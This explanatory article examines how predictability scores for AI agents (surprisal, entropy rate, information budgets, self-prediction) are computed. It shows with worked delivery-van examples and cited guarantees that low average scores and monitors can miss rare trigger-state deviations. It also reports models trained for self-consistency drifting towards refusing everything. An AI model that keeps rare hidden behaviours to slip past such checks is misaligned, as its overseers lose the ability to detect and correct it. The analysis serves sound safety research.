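# Average-case predictability scores and rare deviations in otherwise predictable AI behaviour

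## What do average predictability scores measure?

A predictability score measures how easily someone could forecast the behaviour of an agent, a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The scores come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers use them to describe trained agents, and some also build them into training to make agents easier to forecast. The motive is mostly practical. People who share a road with a robot need to guess its next move, and an overseer (the person or system that decides, from evidence, how far to trust an agent) would like the agent's future behaviour to resemble its current behaviour.

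Average predictability scores measure how hard a system's behaviour is to forecast, usually by giving each action a penalty that is higher when the action was harder to forecast, then taking the mean over situations in the proportions in which they occur. A self-driving delivery van might make the same trip every morning, taking the ring road on 99 mornings in 100 and cutting through the back streets on the other. Most people would call the van predictable, and it would get a good score. The back-street morning gets one hundredth of the weight whether the detour is harmless or takes the van past a school at twice the speed limit, because the calculation doesn't include the consequences of the detour.

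### The basic quantities

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. For example, a 20-minute trip logged once a second gives 1,200 of each. A policy is the rule, often probabilistic, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. "Take the ring road with probability 0.99" is a complete policy.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what happened. It is measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2, and in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if it is natural. If a predictor gives the ring road 99%, the surprisal is 0.0145 bits on an ordinary morning and 6.64 bits on a back-street one. An event that was certain has a surprisal of zero, and one with probability 0.001 has just under 10 bits. The term is purely technical, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied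 Domains* (2026), which uses surprisal to probe language models, warns against imagining that a model feels surprised.

Entropy is the average surprisal for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. For the van it is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.081 bits per morning, against 1 bit for a fair coin. (Roughly four fifths of the 0.081 comes from the one rare morning. The total is tiny all the same.)

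KL divergence is the average extra surprisal from using one distribution to predict outcomes drawn from another. A predictor that gives the ring road a probability of only 90% averages 0.184 bits of surprisal a morning on this van, while one that uses the true probabilities averages 0.081 bits. The divergence is therefore 0.184 − 0.081 = 0.103 bits.

Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose the van takes the back streets exactly when an electronic sign shows a closure. Reading the sign then removes all the uncertainty about the route, so the mutual information between the two is the full 0.081 bits. If the route doesn't depend on the sign, the mutual information is zero.

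### Three scores that go by one name

Researchers use "predictable" for at least three quantities, and an agent can score well on one and badly on another. One is how much information a policy takes from its observations. Another is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the next state, given the past and full knowledge of the policy. A third is the average surprisal of a particular predictor, which may have a lot of information about the policy or almost none.

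An example with three vans shows how they differ. Each step is one morning, the state is the road the van ends up on, and we make the forecast the night before, when nobody has seen the sign.

| Van | Bits taken from the sign | Entropy rate (bits) | Average surprisal if the predictor gives the ring road 99% (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the back streets when the sign is lit, one morning in 100 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
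| Ignores the sign, takes the back streets at random one morning in 100 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Alternates between the two roads by date | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |

The random van uses no information from the world but still has a positive entropy rate. The alternating van is perfectly predictable to anyone who knows its timetable, but looks erratic to someone who expects it to take the ring road.

A predictor's average surprisal therefore depends on both how random the agent's behaviour is and how far the predictor's forecast is from that behaviour. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) uses the exact relation, in which average surprisal equals the entropy of the behaviour plus the KL divergence from the behaviour to the predictor's forecast. In the 90% example above, the average surprisal of 0.184 bits is the sum of 0.081 bits of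 entropy and 0.103 bits of divergence. The alternating van's 3.33 bits are all divergence.

*mini-psych-agent* (2026) scores language-model agents by how probable their choices are under a recurrent neural network that serves as a model of human behaviour. It notes that a better score can mean either that the agent is closer to people or only that it varies less. Suppose the network gives one option 70% and the other 30%. An agent that always picks the more probable option averages 0.51 bits, while an agent that reproduces the human frequencies exactly averages 0.88 bits, a worse score that makes it look less human. The paper also cautions that good predictions on held-out human data do not establish that the network's probabilities are accurate after histories that were rare or absent in its training data, which matters when assessing rare behaviour.

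The choice of predictor also matters for text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) scores stories by mean surprisal per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), in nats, under a "reader" model. It finds that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes a model's writing more predictable. For one family, OLMo-2, the size of the drop in surprisal depended on whether the reader was a related or unrelated model. The first few tokens of any story also have high surprisal, because nothing has yet indicated what the story is about, and this can distort the average. The scores meant little until every story was put in a common frame.

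### Putting a price on observations

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more. This training does not discourage the policy from depending on every detail of its input. A car's lane-keeping camera may deliver millions of bits, though steering needs only a few. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) penalises a policy for the bits it uses. Earlier research had compressed agents' inputs one observation at a time, whereas this paper compressed whole sequences. Several later papers on predictable agents contrast their methods with this one.

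The method trains three neural networks together. An encoder, φ(z_t | s_t), turns the current state s_t into a short internal code z_t. A policy, π(a_t | z_t), chooses the action a_t from the code alone, so information the encoder drops cannot influence behaviour. A latent model, m(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t), predicts the next code from the current code and action, before the agent observes the next state.

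At each step the agent gets the ordinary reward r minus a charge for information:

$$\tilde r = r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,\big[\log \phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}) - \log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here λ is the price per bit, and the bracket compares two probabilities for the code that came up, one from before looking and one from after. Suppose the encoder, having seen the new state, gave this code probability 0.8. If the latent model had also given it 0.8, looking added nothing and the charge is zero. If the latent model had given it 0.1, the observation supplied log₂(0.8/0.1) = 3 bits and the agent loses 3λ of reward. (The charge on a single step can come out negative. Averaged over the encoder's own draws it is a KL divergence, which cannot.)

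Nobody has to guess λ. The researcher fixes a budget of C bits, and training solves

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[I(s_{1:\infty};z_{1:\infty})\big]\le C,$$

where I is the mutual information between the whole sequence of states and the whole sequence of codes, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. That mutual information is too hard to compute directly. The algorithm instead holds down the discounted sum of the per-step charges, which serves as an upper bound on it, and adjusts λ during training until the agent meets the budget. The budget is an expectation, though. An episode that uses fifty times C breaks no rule if enough cheap episodes surround it.

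An agent under such a limit can use less information by forecasting better. It can also go where forecasting is easy, so the method changes its behaviour as well as its internal codes. Earlier compression methods treated each observation separately, so they counted information even when the agent could have worked it out from the previous step.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared compression methods at equal bit rates on four standard simulated control tasks and two more in which the agent sees only images. On Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, their agent earned a return (total reward) of 3,562 at 0.3 bits per observation. An older compression method with recurrent memory added earned 1,978, and the versions without memory earned about 530. Compared with ordinary training, however, a policy limited to few bits will often earn less on the task it was trained on. The researchers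 call this their method's main limitation and say it is probably irreconcilable.

Two driving simulations show how penalising the use of information changes behaviour. In both, the car earns reward for driving fast without hitting anyone. In the first, the car can overtake by pulling into the oncoming lane, and policies compressed to lower bit rates passed fewer cars. In the second, the car stays in its own lane, and compressed policies kept further back from the car ahead because the policy used more bits per observation within 15 metres of another vehicle. Passing and tailgating both require precise information about where the other cars are, and training penalised the use of that information. The same work reports that compressed policies were more robust to missing or corrupted observations, and proves that a tight limit on bits bounds how much return the agent loses when it acts without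 observing.

This score does not measure the agent's own randomness. A van that rolls dice and never reads the sign takes in zero bits, so it meets any budget. In the experiments, low information use and regular behaviour tend to occur together, but the definition does not require this.

### Penalising the randomness itself

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, aimed at that randomness directly. Their method, Predictability-Aware RL, subtracts the entropy rate from the reward:

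$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] - k\,\bar h^{\pi}$$

The constant k sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability. When the next state depends only on the present state and action, the entropy rate has a simple form. Each state x has a local entropy, which is the uncertainty about the next state given that the agent is in x and follows its policy:

$$l^{\pi}(x) = -\sum_y P_\pi(x,y)\log P_\pi(x,y)$$

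The entropy rate is the long-run average of local entropy along the agent's path. Local entropy can be added up step by step like an ordinary reward, but it depends on the policy, so it shifts every time training changes the policy. The standard theory requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action.

They get around this by using a surrogate, s(x, u), the entropy of the next state once the agent has taken action u in state x. It depends only on the world. On average, it never exceeds the local entropy, and the two are equal whenever the policy is deterministic. There is always a deterministic policy that minimises the surrogate's average, and any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. However, the surrogate leaves out randomness in the policy's choice of actions. In a fully deterministic world with two buttons that lead to different states, an agent that presses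 one at random has an entropy rate of 1 bit per step but a surrogate of zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider this partly a benefit, since it leaves the agent free to explore while it learns.

In practice the agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so a second network learns to predict the next state, and the entropy estimate comes from averaging the logarithm of that network's squared error over all steps. The logarithm reduces the effect of outliers. An error 100 times the usual size adds about 9.2 to the value for its step, which raises the average over a thousand-step trajectory by less than 0.01.

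The highway results look much like the compressed drivers'. Compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent with k = 1 cut its average speed from 5.62 to 5.05 and stopped overtaking. Its episodes lasted longer (29.6 steps against 24.4), so total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 even though it earned less per step, and the spread of rewards across runs shrank from 6.7 to about 2. The entropy rate fell from −0.88 to −1.51. (Entropy can go below zero for continuous quantities such as position, so only the differences mean anything here.)

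The penalised agents' driving looked careful on the highway, but in the roundabout they held a constant high speed to get through as fast as possible, because most of the unpredictability was there and leaving reduced the penalty. The objective rewards spending less time in uncertain places and has no term for care, so whether it produces cautious driving depends on the road.

Surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, a 2021 method from Berseth and colleagues, penalises an agent for visiting states that are improbable given where it usually goes. This differs from penalising moves that are hard to predict, and only the latter penalty concerns forecasting what comes next. An agent that shuttles between two states forever, like the alternating van, has an entropy rate of zero, even though its location on a random day carries one bit of uncertainty.

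You et al. instead measured surprisal with a particular predictor. They object that penalising the use of information deprives the policy of things it needs to know. Their agent can use its observations without penalty, and a predictor trained alongside it tries to guess each action from the previous action and the internal codes for the states on either side. The reward is increased by α times the log-probability the predictor gave to the actual action, where α is a small constant. On Humanoid Walk, which was the hardest of their body-control tasks from that suite judging by the scores, this agent averaged 479 over 20 runs, against 317 for the same algorithm without the bonus and 53 for their reimplementation of Robust Predictable Control. Its movements were also more regular by a test that didn't involve the predictor. The file-compression program bzip2 shrank its recorded trajectories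 further than any rival's, and on the walking task, raising α a hundredfold halved the compressed size.

Oddly, the predictor's input includes the state after the action. In simple physics one can often work out a push from where the object went, so even an erratic action might look predictable in hindsight. The bzip2 result suggests that this did not spoil the method in practice. The three researchers give poker as an example of the method's limits, because a player whose habits others can read will lose.

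### Networks that learn to predict themselves

All these methods let the behaviour and the forecast adapt to each other, so an agent can improve its score by becoming easier to predict. The same thing happens inside networks that have no environment and take no actions. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained image and text classifiers to predict the activations of some of their own inner layers as well as the class. Training minimised the classification error plus a coefficient times the mean squared error of the self-prediction. The true activations also depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the self-prediction error either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

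They tried three tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), with ten runs of each variant. They used two measures of complexity. One is the spread of the weights in the final layer, which they chose because a network with many weights near zero in effect ignores some of its inputs. The other is the real log canonical threshold, a quantity from statistical learning theory that acts as an effective count of parameters and is lower when the network could fit its data with fewer. Before taking either measurement, they removed the extra outputs so that all networks had the same shape.

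Both measures were lower with self-prediction than without it on all three tasks. The threshold fell further as self-prediction got more weight. The spread of the network's weights did so less reliably, and on CIFAR-10 it showed no steady trend. Accuracy hardly changed, with a small gain on film reviews. The exceptions were the two smallest digit networks (64 and 128 hidden units) at the two heaviest self-prediction weights, where learning of the main task broke down and the threshold had no meaningful value. Estimating the threshold is also delicate and relies on settings chosen partly by eye. Still, the results are consistent enough to take seriously as evidence that training a network to predict itself makes it simpler.

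A network that becomes simpler for itself to predict might also become easier for others to read. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers to predict their own attention, the pattern of weights that sets how much each part of a picture influences the output. Other networks then had to tell real attention patterns from scrambled ones, where guessing would score 50%. When the observed network had learned to predict its own attention, the observers got 80.87% right if they had the same training and 70.61% if they did not. When it had not, they got 54.58% and 52.78%. Pairs of self-predicting networks also did better at colouring in a picture together without overlapping, with an average reward of 2.04 against 1.76 for ordinary pairs. However, the self-predicting networks had an additional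 component that switched some attention scores off entirely. The resulting sparser patterns may be easier to tell from scrambled ones, and the experiment does not separate that from the effect of self-prediction.

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) builds on the 2024 result but has a network predict what would happen if someone altered part of its internal structure. This is closer to knowing how the network works than to knowing its present state.

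For language models, the closest successor is *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model's description of its behaviour and the behaviour itself to agree. In its cleanest experiment, the model learns to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then has to state the bias. The reward is the log-likelihood of the model's own flips under the bias it stated. This is the negative of a self-predictability score, which is the average surprisal of an agent's behaviour under the agent's own predictive model. For 40 coins whose biases the model had never had to state, the fit between the stated bias and the share of heads in the model's own flips rose from an R² of −0.23 (worse than guessing the mean every time) to 0.65. It reached 0.64 on ten coins left out of this training.

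The reward can also change behaviour, and Pres and colleagues used it that way in a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests. With stated rules as the target, the success rate of attacks on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%. However, models could improve agreement by changing either their rules or their behaviour, which caused problems here. Without further constraints, they drifted towards rules such as "be safe", which fit anything, and a model that says it will refuse everything and then does so is perfectly consistent. The researchers had to add structured questions and rewards for engaging with requests to keep the agreement meaningful. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, since the reward only affects behaviour that appears in the training samples.

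A model can also get better at predicting itself without becoming simpler. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Premakumar's classifiers predicted their activations in the same pass that produced them, so training could keep the predictions matched to the activations. When a language model states how often it will do something across many situations, there is no such direct link between the prediction and the behaviour.

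### What the average runs over

Most of these scores have the same skeleton. Write μ(x) for the share of its time that an agent spends in state x, and c(x) for the expected cost in that state. Then

$$\text{score} = \sum_x \mu(x)\,c(x)$$

For Robust Predictable Control, c is the information charge (with later steps discounted). For Predictability-Aware RL it is the local entropy or its surrogate, and for a predictor it is surprisal. The classifiers and language models also fit this form, with training images or prompts in place of states. The agent can lower c by behaving more regularly in the states it visits, and it can shift μ towards states where c was already low, as the cars did when they stopped overtaking.

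Some scores average over a shorter period. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) monitor deployed agents by dividing the mutual information between what the agent observes and does and what happens next by the summed entropies of observation, action and outcome. They recompute this ratio over a sliding window and raise an alarm when it, or one of three related measures, moves more than three standard deviations from normal. In 168 trials with a simulated running robot, this method detected 89.3% of disturbances, while monitoring the reward detected 44.0%. The ratio settled near one third in all 21 agents, which they interpret as a signature of agency. Three equal entropies and a fully determined outcome would also give exactly one third, so the value alone is weak evidence for that interpretation. The detection result doesn't depend on the interpretation, but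 the disturbances in those trials were long enough to fill the window, whereas a single unusual step would be averaged with the ordinary steps around it.

Each of these scores is an average over the states the agent visits. Shortening the window changes which visits count, and changing the predictor changes how much each visit contributes to the score.

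## How much rare deviation can a good average score hide?

Suppose a delivery company tests its driving software on 10,000 trips and then installs it in a fleet that makes 100 million. On one trip in a million, a van comes to an odd arrangement of roadworks signs and drives through the barrier. The arrangement of signs is a trigger state, a rare state in which an agent acts differently from its usual pattern, and driving through the barrier is the rare deviation. The probability of a deviation per trajectory (here, one trip) is written ε, so ε is 0.000001. Test trips and delivery trips come from the same mix of roads and weather, so ε is the same in both.

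The company should expect 0.01 deviations in the test and 100 in deployment. The test has a 99% chance of containing none, while deployment is almost certain to contain at least one. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) calls this situation the "hidden-mode regime", where the expected number of rare cases is far below one in the evaluation sample but about one or more in deployment. A test 100 times larger would be expected to contain one deviation, but would still contain none 37% of the time. Forecasts from a test of that size can vary a lot, because one more or one fewer rare case changes the fit.

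### What the deviation adds to the average

Let a predictor give the deviation a probability of q on every trip, and ordinary driving 1 − q. The average surprisal, in bits per trajectory, is

$$\varepsilon\,\log_2\frac{1}{q}\;+\;(1-\varepsilon)\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-q}$$

The first term is the surprisal of the deviation multiplied by how often it happens. The second is the small surprisal added to ordinary trips because the predictor gave the deviation some probability, and it comes to about 1.44q bits when q is small. The total is lowest when q equals ε, as it does in this table. The formula leaves out the surprisal from ordinary variation in speed and route, which would add to the total.

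| ε and q | Surprisal of the deviation (bits) | Average cost (bits per trajectory) | Expected in 10,000 test trips | Expected in 100 million deployed trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 19.9 | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 100 |
| One in a thousand | 10.0 | 0.011 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.29 | 500 | 5 million |

In the last row, the van crashes on one trip in 20. It still scores better than a van that drives perfectly and then picks at random between two equally good parking bays, because that random choice adds a penalty of 1 bit per trajectory.

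An effect of 0.00002 bits is also too small to measure. If the surprisal of ordinary trips has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the average over 10,000 trips has a standard error of 0.01 bits, nearly 500 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take over 2 billion trips, during which the vans would go through about 2,000 barriers.

A worse predictor hardly changes this. If it gives the deviation a probability of one in a trillion, a million times too low, the surprisal doubles to 40 bits and the deviation's contribution to the average rises to 0.00004 bits. Deviations that last for many steps add more. A van that behaves bizarrely for 1,000 steps, at 10 bits of surprisal each, produces 10,000 bits in total, but this adds only 0.01 bits to the average per trajectory.

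### Rare errors in learned predictors

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proves a general version of this arithmetic for agents that plan with a learned predictor of their environment. If the predictor's KL divergence from the ideal predictor averages η bits per episode, the divergence after a history that occurs with probability p can reach but not exceed η/p.

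A two-round example shows that the factor 1/p is the best possible. In the first round, a signal appears with probability p, and the learned and ideal predictors agree on that probability. After the signal, the next outcome is certain, but the learned predictor gives it a probability of only 2^−d. The average divergence is exactly pd, while the divergence after the signal is d. With d = 1, the learned predictor gives a certain outcome a probability of only 1/2, yet the average divergence still goes to zero as p does. Suwandi's predictor forecasts the world's responses rather than the agent's actions, but the calculation is the same for both. For a history that occurs once in a million episodes, the resulting guarantee is empty unless η is below about 0.000003 bits.

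The errors on rare histories add up in the average. A thousand separate triggers, each with a probability of one in a million and an error of 20 bits, would together add 0.02 bits to the average. A low average therefore limits how many bad triggers there can be, though it barely constrains any one of them.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, reach a similar result for a predictor trained on a mixture of environments. In an environment that makes up a share w of the mixture, the extra prediction error can be of order η/w, even though it is at most 0.69η when averaged over the whole mixture. They prove this by picking an opening sequence that is rare in the mixture but certain to occur in one particular environment, and replacing the predictions that follow it with coin tosses. If the opening has a probability of one in a million, each replacement adds at most a millionth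 of a bit on average, so 10,000 predictions in a row can be replaced within a total limit of 0.01 bits.

An agent's choices can change how often a rare state comes up, which the discussion so far has held constant. In another of Suwandi's examples, an agent makes a series of choices between two options, and a predictor estimates the chance of a reward at the end. The predictor gives "always the first option" a 75% chance when the true chance is 25%. Every other sequence has a 50% chance, which the predictor gets right. With 20 choices, an agent that chooses at random hits the mispredicted sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the average. But an agent that plans with this predictor picks that sequence every time.

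Li and Teng show that if the mixture shifts but no environment becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the average extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. They also show that giving a rare family of environments a share λ of the training data replaces 1/w with 1/λ in the guarantee for that family. This helps someone who already knows which family matters, but the company in the example has no reason to collect extra footage of those signs.

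### What a low average rules out

Markov's inequality gives a guarantee in the other direction. For discrete outcomes surprisal is never negative, so very surprising trajectories pull the average up and nothing can pull it back down. For any threshold t,

$$P(\text{surprisal}\ge t)\;\le\;\frac{\text{average surprisal}}{t}$$

If a tenth of all trips had 20 bits or more, the average would be at least 2 bits, even if every other trip had none.

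To exclude the running example, the company would have to show that fewer than one trip in a million reaches 19.9 bits. The average score, which includes all ordinary variation, would have to be below 0.00002 bits per trip. To lower the limit to one trip in 100 million, the average would have to be below 0.0000002 bits.

Real averages are nowhere near this. The van that takes the back streets on one morning in 100 averages 0.081 bits, so the inequality allows up to 0.4% of trips, or about 400,000 in 100 million, to have a surprisal of 19.9 bits or more. For an agent that averages 30 bits over a long trajectory, the upper limit on the probability of such a surprisal is 1.5, which excludes nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

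Most of an ordinary agent's average score comes from harmless variation, which better prediction can't remove. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for monitoring the risk of deployed AI systems, gives a bound of the same type, and its numerator also includes the irreducible entropy. Subtracting the harmless part first doesn't work, because the remainder can be negative on a single trajectory, and Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity. Scores for continuous quantities can also be negative, so the inequality doesn't apply to them either.

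No argument from the average alone would give a much tighter limit. In the running example, the exact average is 0.0000214 bits, so the inequality limits deviations to 1.07 per million trips, close to the true rate of 1 per million. But the same average can come from a great many harmless trips or a few disastrous ones. The inequality also limits only how often behaviour is surprising, so it doesn't limit predictable crashes.

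### The guarantees in Robust Predictable Control

Eysenbach and colleagues prove two guarantees for agents with an information budget of C. One compares the agent with an "open-loop" version of itself that acts blind, using only its latent model's forecasts. The blind version's expected return is at most

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

below the ordinary agent's, where R_max is the largest return any trajectory can earn. If C is small, looking at the world can't have made much difference to the agent's average return. One might hope that this also excludes an expensive reaction to a rare observation.

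The proof has two steps. First, the gap in expected return is at most R_max times the total variation distance between the two versions' trajectory distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two versions. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, and the KL divergence is at most the budget C. The inequality here uses nats, so a budget in bits must be converted first.

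At the Walker robot's 0.3 bits per observation, a run of 100 steps uses 30 bits, or 20.8 nats. The square root of half that is 3.2, so the guarantee is that acting blind lowers the return by at most 3.2 times R_max. But the proof requires returns to lie between zero and R_max, so no agent can lose more than R_max anyway, and the guarantee adds no information.

Eysenbach and colleagues say their result is useful only if C is below 2 nats. At a discount factor of 0.99, that means less than 0.02 nats, or 0.029 bits, per step. Their experiments used 0.1 to 10 bits per observation, so even the tightest budget was more than three times this limit.

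A far smaller budget would still leave room for the deviation. To recognise the trigger, the van's encoder needs to flag an event with a probability of one in a million, which takes the same 0.00002 bits per trajectory as before. The 30-bit budget is about 1.4 million times that. With a budget of only 0.00002 bits, the guarantee improves to 0.0027 times R_max, which looks reassuring until one asks what R_max is. If some trajectories end in large losses, the proof goes through only with the whole range from the worst return to the best in place of R_max. Say an ordinary trip earns 1 and a crash costs a million. The range is then about a million, and the guarantee allows an average difference of about 2,700 per trip. The crashes actually cost 1 per trip on average, enough to cancel everything the vans earn, and this is well inside the limit. (As stated, the result limits only how much worse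 the blind agent does, whereas here the blind van does better because it never reacts to the signs. The same proof works in both directions.)

The other guarantee concerns individual environments, which sounds closer to what an overseer wants. It treats a random environment as a mixture of fixed ones, each described by a string of b random bits. The probability that the return in one fixed environment differs from the overall expected return by more than δ is supposed to be at most

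$$\frac{C+1}{2b\delta^2-1}$$

As written, this formula can't hold in general. Suppose the return is 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss, and the environment is described with 100 random bits, 99 of which do nothing. A policy that observes nothing has C = 0. The formula then gives at most a 3% chance that the return differs from its average by more than 0.4, but it differs by 0.5 every time. The theorem that the proof borrows from learning theory concerns a learner's average error over a sample of independent examples, with the number of examples in place of b. Read that way, the guarantee may well be sound, but it again concerns an average and doesn't constrain what happens on the one trip with the odd signs.

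### Deviations that add nothing to the score

The entropy rate measures uncertainty for someone who already knows the policy. If the policy is to drive through the barrier with probability 1 whenever the signs look a certain way, that person knows what the van will do when those signs appear. Whether the signs will appear may be uncertain, but that uncertainty comes from the world and exists with or without the deviation. In a deterministic world, a van that always crashes at those signs and a van that never does both have an entropy rate of zero.

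The surrogate that Jarne Ornia and colleagues use in training also ignores randomness in the policy's choices, so it is zero for every policy in a deterministic environment. A software agent whose commands always have the same effect scores zero whether it does its job or wipes a disk on a certain date. Minimising the true entropy rate wouldn't rule out the disk-wiping either, because every deterministic policy has the minimum rate in such an environment.

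In practice the estimate comes from a network's prediction errors, so an unfamiliar deviation has some effect on it. If every error on the crash trip is 100 times the usual size, the average over a million trips rises by 0.0000092, far less than the spread of 0.06 in the entropy rate of the most heavily penalised highway agent. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true surrogate when the network is accurate, but the proof assumes that the error is small for every action in every state. That assumption is hardest to believe for a trigger state that never came up in training.

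With a self-predictability score, the predictor is the agent's own model, which may predict the deviation well. Suppose the model forecasts each action after the latest observation and assigns the crash a probability of 99% once the signs are visible. The crash then has a surprisal of 0.0145 bits and adds about 0.000000015 bits to the average. The safe van that picks a parking bay at random averages 1 bit per trip, roughly 70 million times as much. Even if the model must forecast before the trip starts, the deviation adds only 0.00002 bits to the average when the model has the deviation's frequency right.

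An outside predictor that had never seen the signs might assign the same crash a surprisal of 20 bits or more, so the choice of predictor matters far more for the rare trip than for ordinary ones.

### Why the unlimited penalty doesn't help a finite test

However, log loss (scoring by surprisal) punishes overconfidence without limit, because log(1/q) grows to infinity as q falls towards zero. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the logarithmic score for an event with a forecast probability of zero as minus infinity. A predictor that gave the crash zero probability would therefore have an infinite average surprisal, however small ε was. So a finite true average shows that the predictor hasn't given zero probability to anything that actually happens.

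This is correct, but the penalty grows very slowly. The crash would add even one bit per trajectory in the running example only if the predictor gave it a probability of about 2^−1,000,000.

The more serious problem is that the company only has a test average. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so a predictor isn't penalized for making q too low unless the trigger comes up. In 99 tests out of 100, a predictor with q = 0 scores slightly better than one with the correct q, by 0.0000014 bits per trip, because it gave no probability to a crash. In the remaining test the van crashes, almost certainly only once. The overconfident predictor's average goes to infinity, and the correct one's jumps to 0.002 bits, about 100 times its true value of 0.00002. No test of 10,000 trips would give a figure near that true value.

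Li and Teng find the same difficulty in training. With enough training sequences, a learned predictor's KL divergence from the ideal one is very likely to be close to the limit set by its design and optimisation, and the chance of a larger error falls exponentially as the sample grows. The constants depend on the distribution, so rare events may require a great many sequences. Yet the expected divergence can be infinite for every finite sample, because the predictor may give zero probability to something that never appeared in its data. In the running example, a predictor that counted outcomes on 10,000 trips would give a crash zero probability 99 times in 100. Li and Teng get a finite result by measuring squared error instead, which can't exceed 2 on a single prediction. But this also limits the crash's contribution to the average to two millionths per prediction.

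Scoring software often removes the infinite penalty. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, score language-model agents on how likely they think they are to succeed at each step of a task. They treat the logarithmic score as the standard unbounded choice, but clip probabilities at one in a million before applying it, which caps the penalty for any single forecast at about 20 bits. This is a sensible way to stop one bad forecast from dominating a benchmark score. With clipping, though, a forecaster who called an event impossible gets the same penalty when it happens as one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance. The same clipping in the running example would limit the crash's contribution to the average to at most 0.00002 bits.

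## Does training for predictability change what an agent does in rare states?

In the running example, the van's policy was fixed, and the question was how much one rare crash would change the score. Training changes the policy to improve the score, so a penalty on unpredictable behaviour might remove the rare deviation, or it might make ordinary driving more regular and leave the deviation in place. The outcome depends largely on how the penalty applies to a response that the agent hardly ever uses.

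### What a rare response costs

Take an agent that earns reward and pays λ for each bit of information it uses, as in Robust Predictable Control. In a trigger state of probability ε, it can keep to its routine or make a special response that earns Δ more reward and uses b more bits. The gain and the charge both arise only on trajectories where the trigger comes up, so choosing the special response changes the average objective by

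$$\varepsilon\,(\Delta-\lambda b)$$

The factor ε multiplies the whole bracket. It sets how much the choice matters to the average, but not which option is better. An agent that maximises this objective departs from routine whenever Δ exceeds λb, whether the trigger comes up daily or once in a million trips. (Δ is a gain in the reward used for training, which may leave out the damage to a barrier.)

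Rarity affects b a little. With the best possible latent model, and counting the small extra penalty on ordinary trips, the total penalty for the response is 21.4 bits per occurrence when the trigger comes up once in a million trips. For a trigger a thousand times rarer, it is 31.3 bits, so the gain needed to justify the response rises by less than half.

Other methods penalize departures from a fixed default policy, and the rarity of a state then has no effect on the best policy there. *A space of goals* (2021) describes one such method from Rubin and colleagues, in which the penalty in each state is based on the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the default. The best policy multiplies the default probability of each action by e^(value/λ), where λ is now the penalty per nat, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the default gives swerving a probability of 0.1%, a gain of 5λ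 raises it to 13% and a gain of 10λ raises it to 96%, however rare the state is. Eysenbach and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for their encoder.

As a result, the average score can improve greatly while the most consequential deviations remain. Suppose there are 1,000 trigger states, each with a probability of one in a million, and a van trained without the penalty has a different special response to each. In 990 of them the response gains 0.05, and in the other ten it gains 50, where an ordinary trip earns 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, each response incurs a penalty of about 0.21. Training to the optimum therefore removes the 990 minor deviations and leaves the ten major ones unchanged. The information used on these states falls a hundredfold, from 0.021 to 0.0002 bits per trajectory.

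A tighter budget raises λ, which would remove more of the deviations. But ordinary trips account for nearly all of the information use that the budget limits, so λ depends mainly on what ordinary driving requires. At any finite λ, a large enough gain from deviating will outweigh the penalty.

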